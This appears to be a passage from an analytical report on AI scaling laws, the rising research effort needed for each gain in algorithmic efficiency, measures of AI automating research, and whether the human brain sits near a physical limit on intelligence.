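Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls smoothly as a power of whichever resource is scarce. If computing is scarce and researchers spend it in the best way, then

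loss = (k / computing)^0.05,

where k is a constant. Ten times the computing lowers the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times the computing, or about a million times as much. If data is the scarce resource, the exponent is 0.095 and halving the loss takes about 1,500 times the data.

The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with little effect on the loss. Researchers could therefore improve the network by paying for more computing, without having to find an ingenious shape for it.

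Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that AI's progress has been impressive per year but poor per unit of resources. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the computing required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. A power law like this eventually grows more slowly than an exponential, but Ord points out that computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable if the resources it requires grow anything like that fast. He finds exponential growth in the computing used by OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Each time the computing was multiplied by the same factor, o1's score on a mathematics contest rose by the same amount.

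Ord's measure of accuracy is only one possible choice. When the loss falls from 6 to 3, accuracy doubles on his measure, but the probability of the right token rises twentyfold. Over that range, the computing required grows roughly as the 4.6th power of that probability, which is still steep but far less steep than the 20th power on Ord's measure.

He also gives two reasons why companies keep spending anyway. When researchers discovered the scaling laws, a large company could still afford thousands of times more computing than the biggest experiment so far had used. The value of a better system may also rise much faster than its accuracy. For example, the forum post *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series* suggests that a $100,000 query might be a bargain if it could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. The post leaves open whether such thresholds exist.

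### The floor under the loss

Nobody can predict text perfectly, because writers could often have continued a sentence in several ways. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, therefore adds a floor to the formula:

loss = floor + A × computing^(−α).

Only the reducible loss, the part above the floor, can shrink. The book treats the formula as a description of a particular range of experiments, not a universal theorem.

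A floor greatly changes the million-fold figure. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, including one called Chinchilla, and fitted a formula with a floor and separate terms for model size and data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fit had stopped too early, and they fitted the formula again to 240 results reconstructed from a chart:

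loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If developers divide their computing between the two in the best proportion, the reducible loss falls as computing to the power of −0.178. Halving it then takes about 49 times the computing. With the original estimates it takes about 88 times. The million-fold figure applies to the *total* loss in a formula that has no floor.

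Ord notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much computing as the model before it. According to these two fits, each increase would have roughly halved the reducible loss, which makes the visible improvement between generations less surprising.

The same formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and about 1.4 trillion training tokens. Larger models and more data could remove at most 0.16 of that loss, and a hundred times the computing would lower it only to 1.89. A floor on the loss makes the curve flatten compared with a power law. This could explain the flattening that Ord observed in the Chinchilla curve, from which he concluded that scaling was even worse than it had looked.

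No one has observed the floor, and the exponent depends on where it is. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, fitted one set of training runs under different assumptions about the floor. A floor near zero gave an exponent of 0.048, and a floor of about 1.05 gave 0.074. Halving the reducible loss takes nearly two million times the computing in the first case and about 12,000 times in the second. A formula with two power laws fitted better than either, and its slower part had an exponent of only 0.03. Their largest model had 2.6 billion parameters, so none of these curves can be safely extended to frontier systems. But they do show that halving the reducible loss can take anything from fifty times the computing to far more than anyone could afford.

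A floor on the loss also does not limit how intelligent a model can become. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) points out that with enough computing, the floor makes up most of the loss, and every sensible way of training gives nearly the same loss. Those small differences may still matter a lot. In a page-long mathematical proof, most tokens are easy to guess, and perhaps a dozen depend on the central idea. A model that starts to get those dozen right has gained an important ability, but its average loss over the page barely changes.

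### Chess, Go and the weather

Long before language models, other fields needed steeply rising amounts of computing to keep improving. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), the survey behind Thorstad's argument about linear gains, compared computing with performance in five of these fields. The US weather agency increased its computing nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, and each tenfold increase in computing went with an improvement of about a third of a degree. In chess and Go, a tenfold increase went with a gain of about 240 to 250 Elo points, so Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of computing, while playing strength followed a power law. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) used a similar chess record to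 cast doubt on an intelligence explosion.

For weather models too, the growth in computing depends on how the gain is measured. Doubling a model's resolution takes about eight times the computing, because the grid gets finer in three dimensions. The main European forecasting centre refined its grid from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. By that rule, 23 times the detail takes about 13,000 times the computing. The computing needed therefore grows as a power law in resolution, but exponentially with each degree taken off the error.

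Thompson and colleagues report that computing explains between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance. Experiments in these fields confirm that more computing helps, but methods improved during the same years, so a simple comparison credits computing with some gains that came from better methods. The survey mentions a study in which a modern chess program would have matched world champion Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, although Deep Blue, which beat him, had needed a supercomputer. The long-run relationship between computing and performance is therefore probably a poor guide to how much one fixed program would improve with ten times the computing.

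### Task length and Epoch's index

METR's time horizon, here the length of task that a system completes half the time, is closer to what people usually mean by intelligence than loss or forecast error is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites METR's finding that the horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025 (95% confidence interval 162 to 223), and every 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). The faster rate multiplies the horizon by 6.9 a year, with an interval of 4.8 to 10.6. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, although the UK's AI Security Institute later estimated about four months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

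The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with about 15 in an earlier analysis.

Progress over the same period looks very different on these two measures. In METR's January table, the horizon grew by a factor of 61, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023) to 214 minutes for GPT-5 (released in August 2025). A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%, which would still leave a factor of about 50. On Epoch's index, the same two models score 125.8 and 150, a gain of 24 points. This report's table extends the recent trends for three years from an arbitrary starting point. It uses Epoch's estimate, cited by Ord, that training computing grows fourfold each year.

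| Year | Training computing | Time horizon | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 minutes | starting score |
| 1 | 4 | 69 minutes | +14 to 15 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 hours | +28 to 30 |
| 3 | 64 | 55 hours | +42 to 45 |

Capability grows faster than computing in the horizon column, but on the index, exponentially growing computing produces only linear gains, as in Ord's complaint. The index behaves much like a logarithm of the horizon, rising around four or five points each time the horizon doubles. Elo has a similar relation to playing strength.

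A task that takes a skilled person twice as long isn't always twice as hard, because it may only offer twice as many chances to make a mistake. Tadepalli cites a model by Ord in which a system has a constant chance of failing in each hour of work. In that model, doubling the horizon means halving the failure rate.

Tadepalli also estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work, assuming that research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do and that AI can perform every task shorter than the horizon. If none of the work is automated at first, one doubling leaves 40% of it, a second leaves 16% and a third about 6%, so each doubling automates a smaller share of the original total than the one before. The 60% figure is based on only 96 tasks, and Tadepalli's range for the underlying estimate allows anything from 30% to 73%.

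METR's current tasks are too short to measure the best systems reliably. In May 2026, METR could only establish that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above that length unreliable. The latest part of the exponential trend is therefore the least certain. Epoch's index extends further. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on it in September 2026, 17 points more than GPT-5 scored 13 months before, which is close to the earlier rate of increase.

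### Separating computing from better methods

The table can't isolate the effect of computing, because developers also improved their methods as they used more computing. Ord cites an Epoch estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. Combined with the fourfold yearly growth in computing, this is equivalent to computing growing about twelvefold each year.

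According to Tadepalli, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) attributed 46% of the growth in METR's horizons to better algorithms and the rest to more computing. The horizon grew by a factor of 6.9 a year, so computing's share of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) is a factor of about 2.8. If computing grew fourfold each year, doubling the horizon by computing alone would take about 2.5 times as much computing. Tadepalli's range for the share due to algorithms is 31% to 71%, which gives between 2.1 and 5.6 times the computing per doubling.

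On this scale, the computing required grows as a fairly mild power law. A horizon ten times as long would take roughly 20 times the computing at the central estimate. If the same split applies to Epoch's index, however, each ten-point gain requires about six times as much computing, so the computing required grows exponentially with the index.

This calculation is rough. The fourfold growth rate comes from earlier models, and there is no public estimate of the computing used to train the closed frontier models of 2026. If their developers increased it by more than four times a year, each doubling of the horizon took more computing than the calculation implies. Computing, research staff and spending on data also grew steadily over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. But the error would have to be much larger than these ranges to raise the figure from 2.5 to a million.

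Ord thinks better algorithms don't solve the underlying problem, because they lower the whole curve of required resources without making it less steep. Experiments by Ferbach and colleagues partly support him. They compared five ways of adjusting a network's weights during training, and the best saved up to 40% of the computing. But in the formula with two power laws, the slower exponent was 0.029 or 0.030 for all five, so the savings don't seem to make the curve less steep.

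However, if researchers cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third every year for ten years, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000. Even if each further level takes ten times the computing of the last, that is enough to gain nearly five more levels with the same amount of computing. In the long run, how much research it takes to keep finding such reductions matters more than how steeply computing needs rise with capability at any one time.

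### Training data

More computing helps only if there is enough data to learn from. Kaplan and colleagues thought the data required would grow slowly, as computing to the power of 0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase model size and data at the same rate, so the data required grows as the square root of computing. If they are right and computing grows fourfold a year, developers need twice as much data every year.

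According to the revised fit of the Chinchilla formula, an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of 1.89, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla and a floor of 1.82. The 1.89 limit holds only for that amount of data and that way of learning from it.

A computational neuroscientist argues in the forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* that limits on data will soon slow AI down. The neuroscientist supposes that developers have used 10% of all books and the internet. If that is right and the amount they need doubles every year, they would use up the rest in a little over three years. Using the rest would also help little, since ten times the data shrinks the data term in the revised Chinchilla formula by a factor of only 2.3. The neuroscientist doubts that simulation can supply the missing data. Go and chess programs could generate unlimited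 games because the simulated game is the real game, while a simulation of the physical world is only as good as the knowledge people put into it.

The 10% is a guess. The post seems to date from 2023, and in a reply to comments its author also relays an estimate that high-quality text would run out the following year. Scores on Epoch's index have kept rising steadily since then, so a shortage of good text, if there is one, hasn't stopped progress. Developers can partly get around a shortage in mathematics and programming, where a system can generate its own attempts and learn from those that pass an automatic check. The author's argument is stronger in fields such as medicine and materials science, where a result may depend on an experiment that takes months however much computing is available.

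One commenter objected more fundamentally that scaling laws describe particular algorithms. People learn to speak and reason from far less text than a language model reads, so a much better way of learning from data must be possible. Ord makes the same point and thinks someone might discover a method with a much less steep curve, which would immediately yield more capability from existing data and computing. But the human example doesn't show how to build such a method or how long it would take to find.

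### Prices

Gundlach and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the price of reaching a given AI benchmark score was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. They also found that running benchmarks on frontier models was becoming more expensive. Frontier costs can rise while a fixed level of performance gets cheaper because each new frontier tends to be reached by larger models that do more computing per question.

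Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall. Tadepalli uses an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, who took the prices of open models that score equally well on graduate-level science questions and removed the effect of improvements in hardware. They found that the computing needed for a given score fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. The estimate comes from a small number of models over a short period. It is close to the factor of three that Ord cites for training, although the two measure different things.

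Suppose each level of performance costs ten times as much per question as the one before. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, then in 12 to 17 months the next level will cost what the current one costs today. A company that always wants the best system would pay ten times more at every step, while a customer willing to stay about a year behind could keep getting better systems for the same price.

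## How much research effort each gain in AI costs

Computing needs fall because people find better methods, and if the hypothesis of rising difficulty is right, those methods should become ever harder to find. Economists have a standard test for this, which compares research on a technology with the resulting improvement. For software, the results support a mild version of the hypothesis. In the fields with estimates, each doubling of efficiency seems to take between 1.2 and 2.3 times as much research as the last. The factor depends heavily on what counts as research effort, and for the largest AI systems the public data on both effort and improvement are poor.

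### Jones's production function

The economist Charles Jones noticed in the 1990s that the number of researchers had grown enormously while economies kept growing at about the same rate. His 1995 equation for this, as Ord writes it, is

progress per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

A is the level of technology, which in work on AI usually means algorithmic efficiency. L is research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, they make less than that because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ / A^β. A team of constant size can therefore keep doubling efficiency at a steady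 pace forever if β is zero, but its growth rate falls as A rises if β is above zero.

Suppose λ is 0.5, β is 1, and 100 researchers are improving efficiency by 40% a year. Once efficiency has doubled, the same team manages only 20% a year. Getting back to 40% takes 400 researchers, because with λ at 0.5 the rate of improvement grows with the square root of their number. Labour therefore has to double twice each time efficiency doubles to keep the rate at 40%, so the return to research, r = λ/β, is 0.5.

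In general, keeping up the pace through one more doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much labour. That is 4 times as much if r is 0.5, twice as much if r is 1, and 1.4 times as much if r is 2. Difficulty therefore rises at every positive value of r. The value 1 matters for a different reason: if AI systems did all the research, it would separate progress that speeds up from progress that slows down. (Ord uses the letter r for another quantity, 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

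In this equation, effort grows exponentially with the number of efficiency doublings, but only as a power law in efficiency itself, with an exponent of 1/r. The equation doesn't include an upper limit on efficiency, so estimating r can't show whether one exists.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which covers much more than software. The paper defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. That number is research spending divided by the average earnings of highly educated workers, so a less able, lower-paid researcher counts for less.

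"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's Law as its main example. The density of transistors on computer chips grew by a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period, research by chip companies and their suppliers grew 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The factor depends on whose spending is counted. It is 8 under a narrow measure and 347 for the chip maker Intel alone.

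Research effort across the US economy had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. In breast cancer research, each clinical trial was associated with about 16 years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but with less than one year by 2006. Research productivity also fell at more than 85% of the companies studied. But in cancer research it rose for about a decade before it fell, and cotton research became slightly more productive on one measure.

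These declines combine how much harder each step became with how many steps researchers took, so they are weaker support for the hypothesis than they seem. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so an 18-fold increase in research works out to only about 15% more researchers per doubling. Bloom and colleagues put β for Moore's Law, their most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, at 0.2, one of the lowest values in their study. That means an r of 5 if λ is 1. For the whole economy they put β at 3.4 (the article that appeared in 2020 gives 3.1), so each doubling of productivity takes roughly ten times as many researchers as the one before.

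Some economists also dispute treating exponential growth as the normal case. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the paper, calls this odd. By its count, chips had become 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times the original density. *Must-Read* argues that it is therefore hardly surprising that this doubling takes, by its figures, 25 times as many researchers as the doubling of 1970 did. An essay in an OECD book describes the same disagreement over crop yields. Constant research effort raised yields by about the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage gain. Bloom and colleagues count this as ideas getting harder to find, but others don't.

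Thorstad's distinction between relative and absolute growth also applies here. For algorithmic efficiency, the relative measure is easier to defend, because halving the computing that a task needs lets the same machines do twice as much of it, however efficient the method already was.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found a more basic problem with the data for the whole economy. Research and productivity both rose so smoothly that their correlation is 0.974, which makes it nearly impossible to separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. For that purpose, 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations. Their estimate of r, about 0.25, is close to the one from Bloom and colleagues. But they could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research as measured here has no effect on productivity,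 so evidence for an effect has to come from elsewhere.

### Estimates for software

As with chips, an early study of machine learning found that many more people joined the field but progress did not visibly speed up. The study, Besiroglu (2020), is described in Clancy's newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*. It measured effort by the number of different people publishing papers on a topic, and progress by scores on standard tests, with 56 measures for computer vision alone. Percentage scores may make the decline in progress per researcher look worse than it is, because each extra point removes a larger share of the remaining errors as accuracy nears 100%.

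Erdil and colleagues avoided this by measuring efficiency. Their best data come from the chess program Stockfish between 2013 and 2024. They converted its gains in Elo rating into gains in computing efficiency, with about 99 points equal to one doubling. They measured research effort by the number of tests contributors ran each day on Fishtest, the platform for trying out changes to the program. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which means that doubling the number of tests made progress about 31% faster, and each doubling of efficiency made it about 28% slower. The estimate of r is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value for chess may be above or below 1.

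Many researchers estimate r with a simpler method, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish, that is 55% divided by 23%, or 2.4, which is three times too high if the fitted value is right. The method works only when efficiency and effort have both been growing steadily for a long time. For example, a team that never grows still makes some progress, and dividing by its growth rate of zero would make r infinite.

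Even the chess estimate has weaknesses. Contributors may run more tests when they see promising ideas, so progress could cause effort as well as result from it. The largest single jump came in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a neural network, but the number of tests on Fishtest leaves out the earlier research that made neural networks work.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only the average rate of improvement over periods of 4 to 21 years. They measured research effort by counting paper authors, and started with a wide range of values for r, from 0.03 to 37.5, which the data then narrowed. SAT solvers, one of the four, are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan under limits such as budgets and capacities.

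| Field | Time for efficiency to double | r | 90% interval | Growth in effort needed per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | about 1.3 to 1.6 years | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | 2.3 times |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.9 times |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.6 times |
| Reinforcement learning (trials needed) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.5 times |
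| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 1.2 times |

The last column is calculated from r, and the interval for chess is calculated from its standard error. Only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1, and that estimate has the weakest evidence behind it. Its doubling time is based on a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and on the usual two-year doubling of Moore's Law.

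The differences between fields matter a great deal over time. The tenth doubling of efficiency takes nearly 2,000 times as much effort as the first at the value for chess, about 77 times as much at the value for computer vision, and 6 times as much at the value for SAT solvers. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses a single value of 1.25 for software, citing Erdil and colleagues.

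Language models may do somewhat better than chess. Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates includes figures from Ho and Whitfill (2025), who put r at 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision. Davidson and Houlden (2025) give 1.2 for computer vision (range 0.4 to 3.6). The central estimates in the comparison lie between about 0.8 and 4. All of them imply that difficulty rises, but none implies a rise close to the tenfold increase per doubling that data for the whole US economy suggest.

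### How fast AI is becoming more efficient

Every estimate of r for AI depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and published figures for that vary widely. The table uses results that Tadepalli collected, converted into yearly gains.

| What stays fixed | Period | Efficiency gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of open models on science questions (computing to run them) | 2024–2025 | 3.2 times | 1.5–6.8 |
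| Performance of language models (computing to train them) | 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.3 |
| Accuracy in classifying images (computing) | 2012–2022 | 2.5 times | 1.4–8.0 |
| Performance of language models, counting only gains that are the same at every scale | 2012–2023 | 1.09 times | none given |

At 3.2 times a year, efficiency doubles in about seven months. At 1.09 times, it takes eight years.

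The lowest figure comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues. They retrained older network designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the savings to the amount of computing frontier developers use. The innovations they could account for made training 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training contributed a factor of 2,700 to that gain, and all the others contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

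The benefit of a new method can grow with the size of the training run, even with no further research. Suppose a new method saves a third of the computing for a small model, so that the old method needs 1.5 times as much. Suppose also that this ratio doubles each time the training run gets a hundred times bigger. For a run a million times bigger, the old method needs 12 times as much computing as the new one.

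Counting the whole factor of 6,930 gives about 2.2 times a year, which is close to the other figures for training. So most of the disagreement is about how much of the gain to attribute to research and how much to growth in computing. A company at the frontier became thousands of times more efficient, while someone training small models gained far less. The full factor probably overstates how much research alone can achieve while computing stays fixed, because some of the gain came from growth in computing. The factor of 2.6 probably understates it, because researchers had to invent the methods that work so well at large scale.

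Estimates also depend on what researchers hold fixed. Epoch has found that the price of a given capability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. These prices also reflect cheaper hardware and companies' pricing decisions. Developers can lower the price without a better method by using more computing to train a model so that it needs less to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the computing for running a model to a tenth takes 10 to 100 times as much computing for training.

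*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, combines many tests into one scale of capability. According to Tadepalli, it attributes 0.30 units of progress a year to software and 0.27 to computing. If computing for training grew 4.5-fold a year, the rate Tadepalli uses, software contributed as much as a 5.3-fold yearly increase in computing would have. This estimate is higher than any figure in the table, but it counts everything besides computing that raises scores, some of which may be better data or training aimed at the tests.

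The value of r can depend heavily on which efficiency estimate is used. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022. Dividing the efficiency estimates by that growth, with both in doublings per year, gives an r of about 1.4 for the highest estimate in the table and about 0.1 for the lowest. At 1.4, each further doubling of efficiency takes about 1.6 times as much research as the last, and at 0.1 it takes about a thousand times as much. The division also combines figures from different periods, and the Stockfish example shows that it can be wrong by a factor of three even with good data.

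### Whether experiments need computing as much as labour

What counts as research effort matters just as much. Suppose efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year, or 1.43 doublings. OpenAI's staff doubled about 1.23 times a year, which makes r about 1.2. But research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only 23% a year, or 0.3 doublings, which makes r nearly 5. Erdil and colleagues note that narrow measures often grow much faster in a young field because they start from a small base. Neither measure is clearly right, because a company's staff make some of its discoveries themselves and learn of others from outside.

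Both counts also leave out computing. AI researchers learn whether an idea works mostly by training a model with it, so they need computers for experiments as well as for the finished product. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore defines growth in research effort as the average growth in researchers, computing for experiments and computing for AI systems that do research, weighted by each one's share of spending. Tadepalli reports a simpler version from Ho and Whitfill, in which computing makes up two-thirds of research spending and grows 3.7-fold a year. In that version, effort doubles about 1.66 times a year and r falls from 1.2 to about 0.9.

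Averaging like this shows how much effort grew in the past, when staff and computing grew together, but not what would happen if a company suddenly had a huge supply of AI researchers and no extra computing for their experiments. That depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Above 1, either input can largely make up for a shortage of the other.

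Tadepalli reports that Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for AI research in two ways and got opposite answers. It was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, when they treated all research computing as the input. When they counted only experiments at the scale of frontier models, it was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, which is effectively zero. If a company's computing grows tenfold but its models also need ten times as much computing to train, it can't run any more frontier-scale experiments than before. By this second measure, computing for research has grown much less than it appears.

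How much extra labour helps depends heavily on the elasticity. In a standard formula where labour and computing start out equally important, a company with a thousand times as much labour but no extra computing increases its research output about 330-fold if the elasticity is 2.58. Output rises about threefold if the elasticity is 0.61, the value that *GATE* uses for how well one task can replace another, and doesn't rise at all if it is zero.

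The central question in the dispute is how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If an idea that works in a small model nearly always works in a large one, they can test thousands of ideas with little compute, and the estimate of 2.58 is the better guide. The results from Gundlach and colleagues are evidence against this. If most of the efficiency gained since 2012 came from changes that help much more at large scale, small experiments would have understated the value of those changes, and researchers might have passed over some of them. But researchers can run an experiment at several small sizes and extrapolate the trend, which is how Gundlach and colleagues got their figures.

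The chess program Stockfish offers a little evidence from another field. Effort is measured by the number of tests, so it reflects the computing available as well as people's work. With a λ of 0.39, ten times as many tests made progress only about 2.5 times as fast. That suggests strongly diminishing returns to running more experiments at once, but Stockfish is small and takes little computing to test, and the figure doesn't measure how well a few clever experiments could replace many. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI companies publish detailed data on what they spend on computing for experiments, which would help to settle how far computing limits automated research.

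### AI systems as researchers

So far, L has meant people. AI systems now do part of the research, and the companies that build them have started to publish measures of how much they do.

Favaro and Wright (2026) sorted Anthropic's research and development on models into 378 kinds of task. They weighted each by the staff time it takes and used Anthropic's own models to rate how far AI has automated it. By this measure, Anthropic's Claude models led 26% of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has published only the totals, without the task list or individual ratings, so outsiders can't check the results.

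The share of tasks Claude does is also different from the gain in speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and without supervision, and the staff moved to the other 74%, they would finish about 1.35 times as fast. In Jones's equation, this is like having 35% more researchers. If r is 1 and efficiency doubles about every eight months, labour has to double in that time to keep up the pace, so a single gain of 35% would offset less than four months of rising difficulty. The effect could be smaller, because supervising takes time, or larger, because AI systems may run analyses that nobody would have had time for.

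In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. Intervening may take only minutes, so the figure doesn't show how much labour the system saves.

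Outside tests are still rare. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original authors may hold competing work to a high standard. Still, the result suggests that AI has reduced the effort of carrying out research much more than the effort of producing research that experts accept.

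Using AI agents for research will make r harder to estimate from now on. Counting each agent as a researcher will show a huge increase in effort, which will make r look too low if much of the agents' work is useless. If only human staff are counted, r will look too high because they will be credited with what the agents achieved.

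## Whether the human brain is near an efficiency limit

The brain claim is that human intelligence is already close to the highest level possible. If so, progress would soon stop even if it were easy and fast, and the rising difficulty of programming intelligence would matter much less.

The brain might be near any of several limits. It might use nearly the least energy its operations require, be nearly as large and fast as a network of neurons can be, learn nearly as much as anything could from the same experience, or be nearly the best design that evolution could reach. Being near one of these limits doesn't mean being near the others. A cheetah may run about as fast as muscle and bone allow, but a car is much faster. The brain seems fairly close to the limit of what neurons can do inside a skull, but machines don't share that limit. Its evolutionary history also counts against the idea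 that better minds get steeply harder to design, at least up to the human level.

### Size and wiring

Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, conclude that our brain is at or near the information-processing limit for any system built from neurons. Heat is not the main limit. Blood carries the heat away, and blood vessels fill about a fourteenth of the brain. Their share doubles each time the brain's radius doubles, so after three doublings they would take up about half the space. The brain would then have roughly 250 times as much room for neurons as it has now.

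Signal speed is a tighter constraint. A thicker axon (the long fibre that carries a neuron's signals) conducts faster, and Cochrane and colleagues assume that doubling the speed takes four times the volume. If every axon thickens this way and the whole brain becomes four times larger, its radius grows by a factor of about 1.59, the cube root of four. Signals then travel twice as fast over 1.59 times the distance, so they cross the brain in about four-fifths of the time. Cochrane and colleagues conclude from this that a brain four times the size would be only about 25% more intelligent, or 15% after allowing for the extra blood vessels.

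The time it takes to cross the brain matters so much because they define intelligence as the amount of memory that a system can compare with its present situation per unit of time. They acknowledge that this "excludes any mention of whether smart algorithms are used". By this definition, someone who learns algebra becomes no more intelligent, and neither does a chess program when its programmers give it a better method of search. Because the argument leaves out algorithms, it can't show that there is a limit to how intelligent better software could make a system.

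The 25% figure is doubtful even if we accept the definition, because the calculation uses all the extra volume for thicker axons and none for more neurons. Suppose the larger brain had axons as thick as ours and four times as many synapses (the junctions between neurons, which Cochrane and colleagues treat as the units of memory). Signals would take 1.59 times as long to cross it, but it would compare about 2.5 times as much memory per unit of time, a gain of 150%.

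Their explanation of why neurons have about 10,000 connections each is more convincing. With more connections, a signal needs fewer steps to get from one synapse to any other, but the extra wiring takes up space and makes every journey longer. They compare three designs:

| Connections per element | Steps needed | Diameter of the brain | Time spent at synapses | Time spent travelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
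| 2 | 50 | 1.25 cm | 100 ms | 1 ms |
| 10,000 (the human brain) | 4 | 10 cm | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Every element to every other | 1 | 100 m | 2 ms | 10,000 ms |

The human design is the fastest of the three, which is good evidence that evolution has tuned the brain well for the parts it has. A machine made of different parts would have a different optimum. If its signals travelled at half the speed of light, they would cross 100 metres in less than a microsecond.

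Cochrane and colleagues conclude that the brain is within 10–20% of its maximum, although their chart shows it 20–30% below an optimum at about twice its present volume. Both figures are relative to the maximum for neurons. They expect computers to keep improving exponentially for a long time and describe them as a possible competitor to our species, so their paper gives little reason to expect machines to stop near our level.

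Michel Hofman, a neuroscientist who models how wiring grows with brain size, estimates that the best brain volume is higher, at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, or two to three times the human average. Douglas Fox's *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011) describes a limit on how small neurons can get. Neurons send signals by opening ion channels, tiny valves that heat can open by accident, and a thin axon has too few channels to average out these errors. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become "impossibly noisy" at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already fire by accident about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would do so more than 100 times a second.

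Laughlin's result is the best evidence that some part of the brain is close to a physical limit. Yet he told Fox that he doubts there is a hard limit on what brains can do, and expects diminishing returns instead. One reason Fox gives is that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes signals travel only about 40% faster. With that figure, signals would take about 12% longer to cross the brain after the fourfold enlargement that Cochrane and colleagues imagine.

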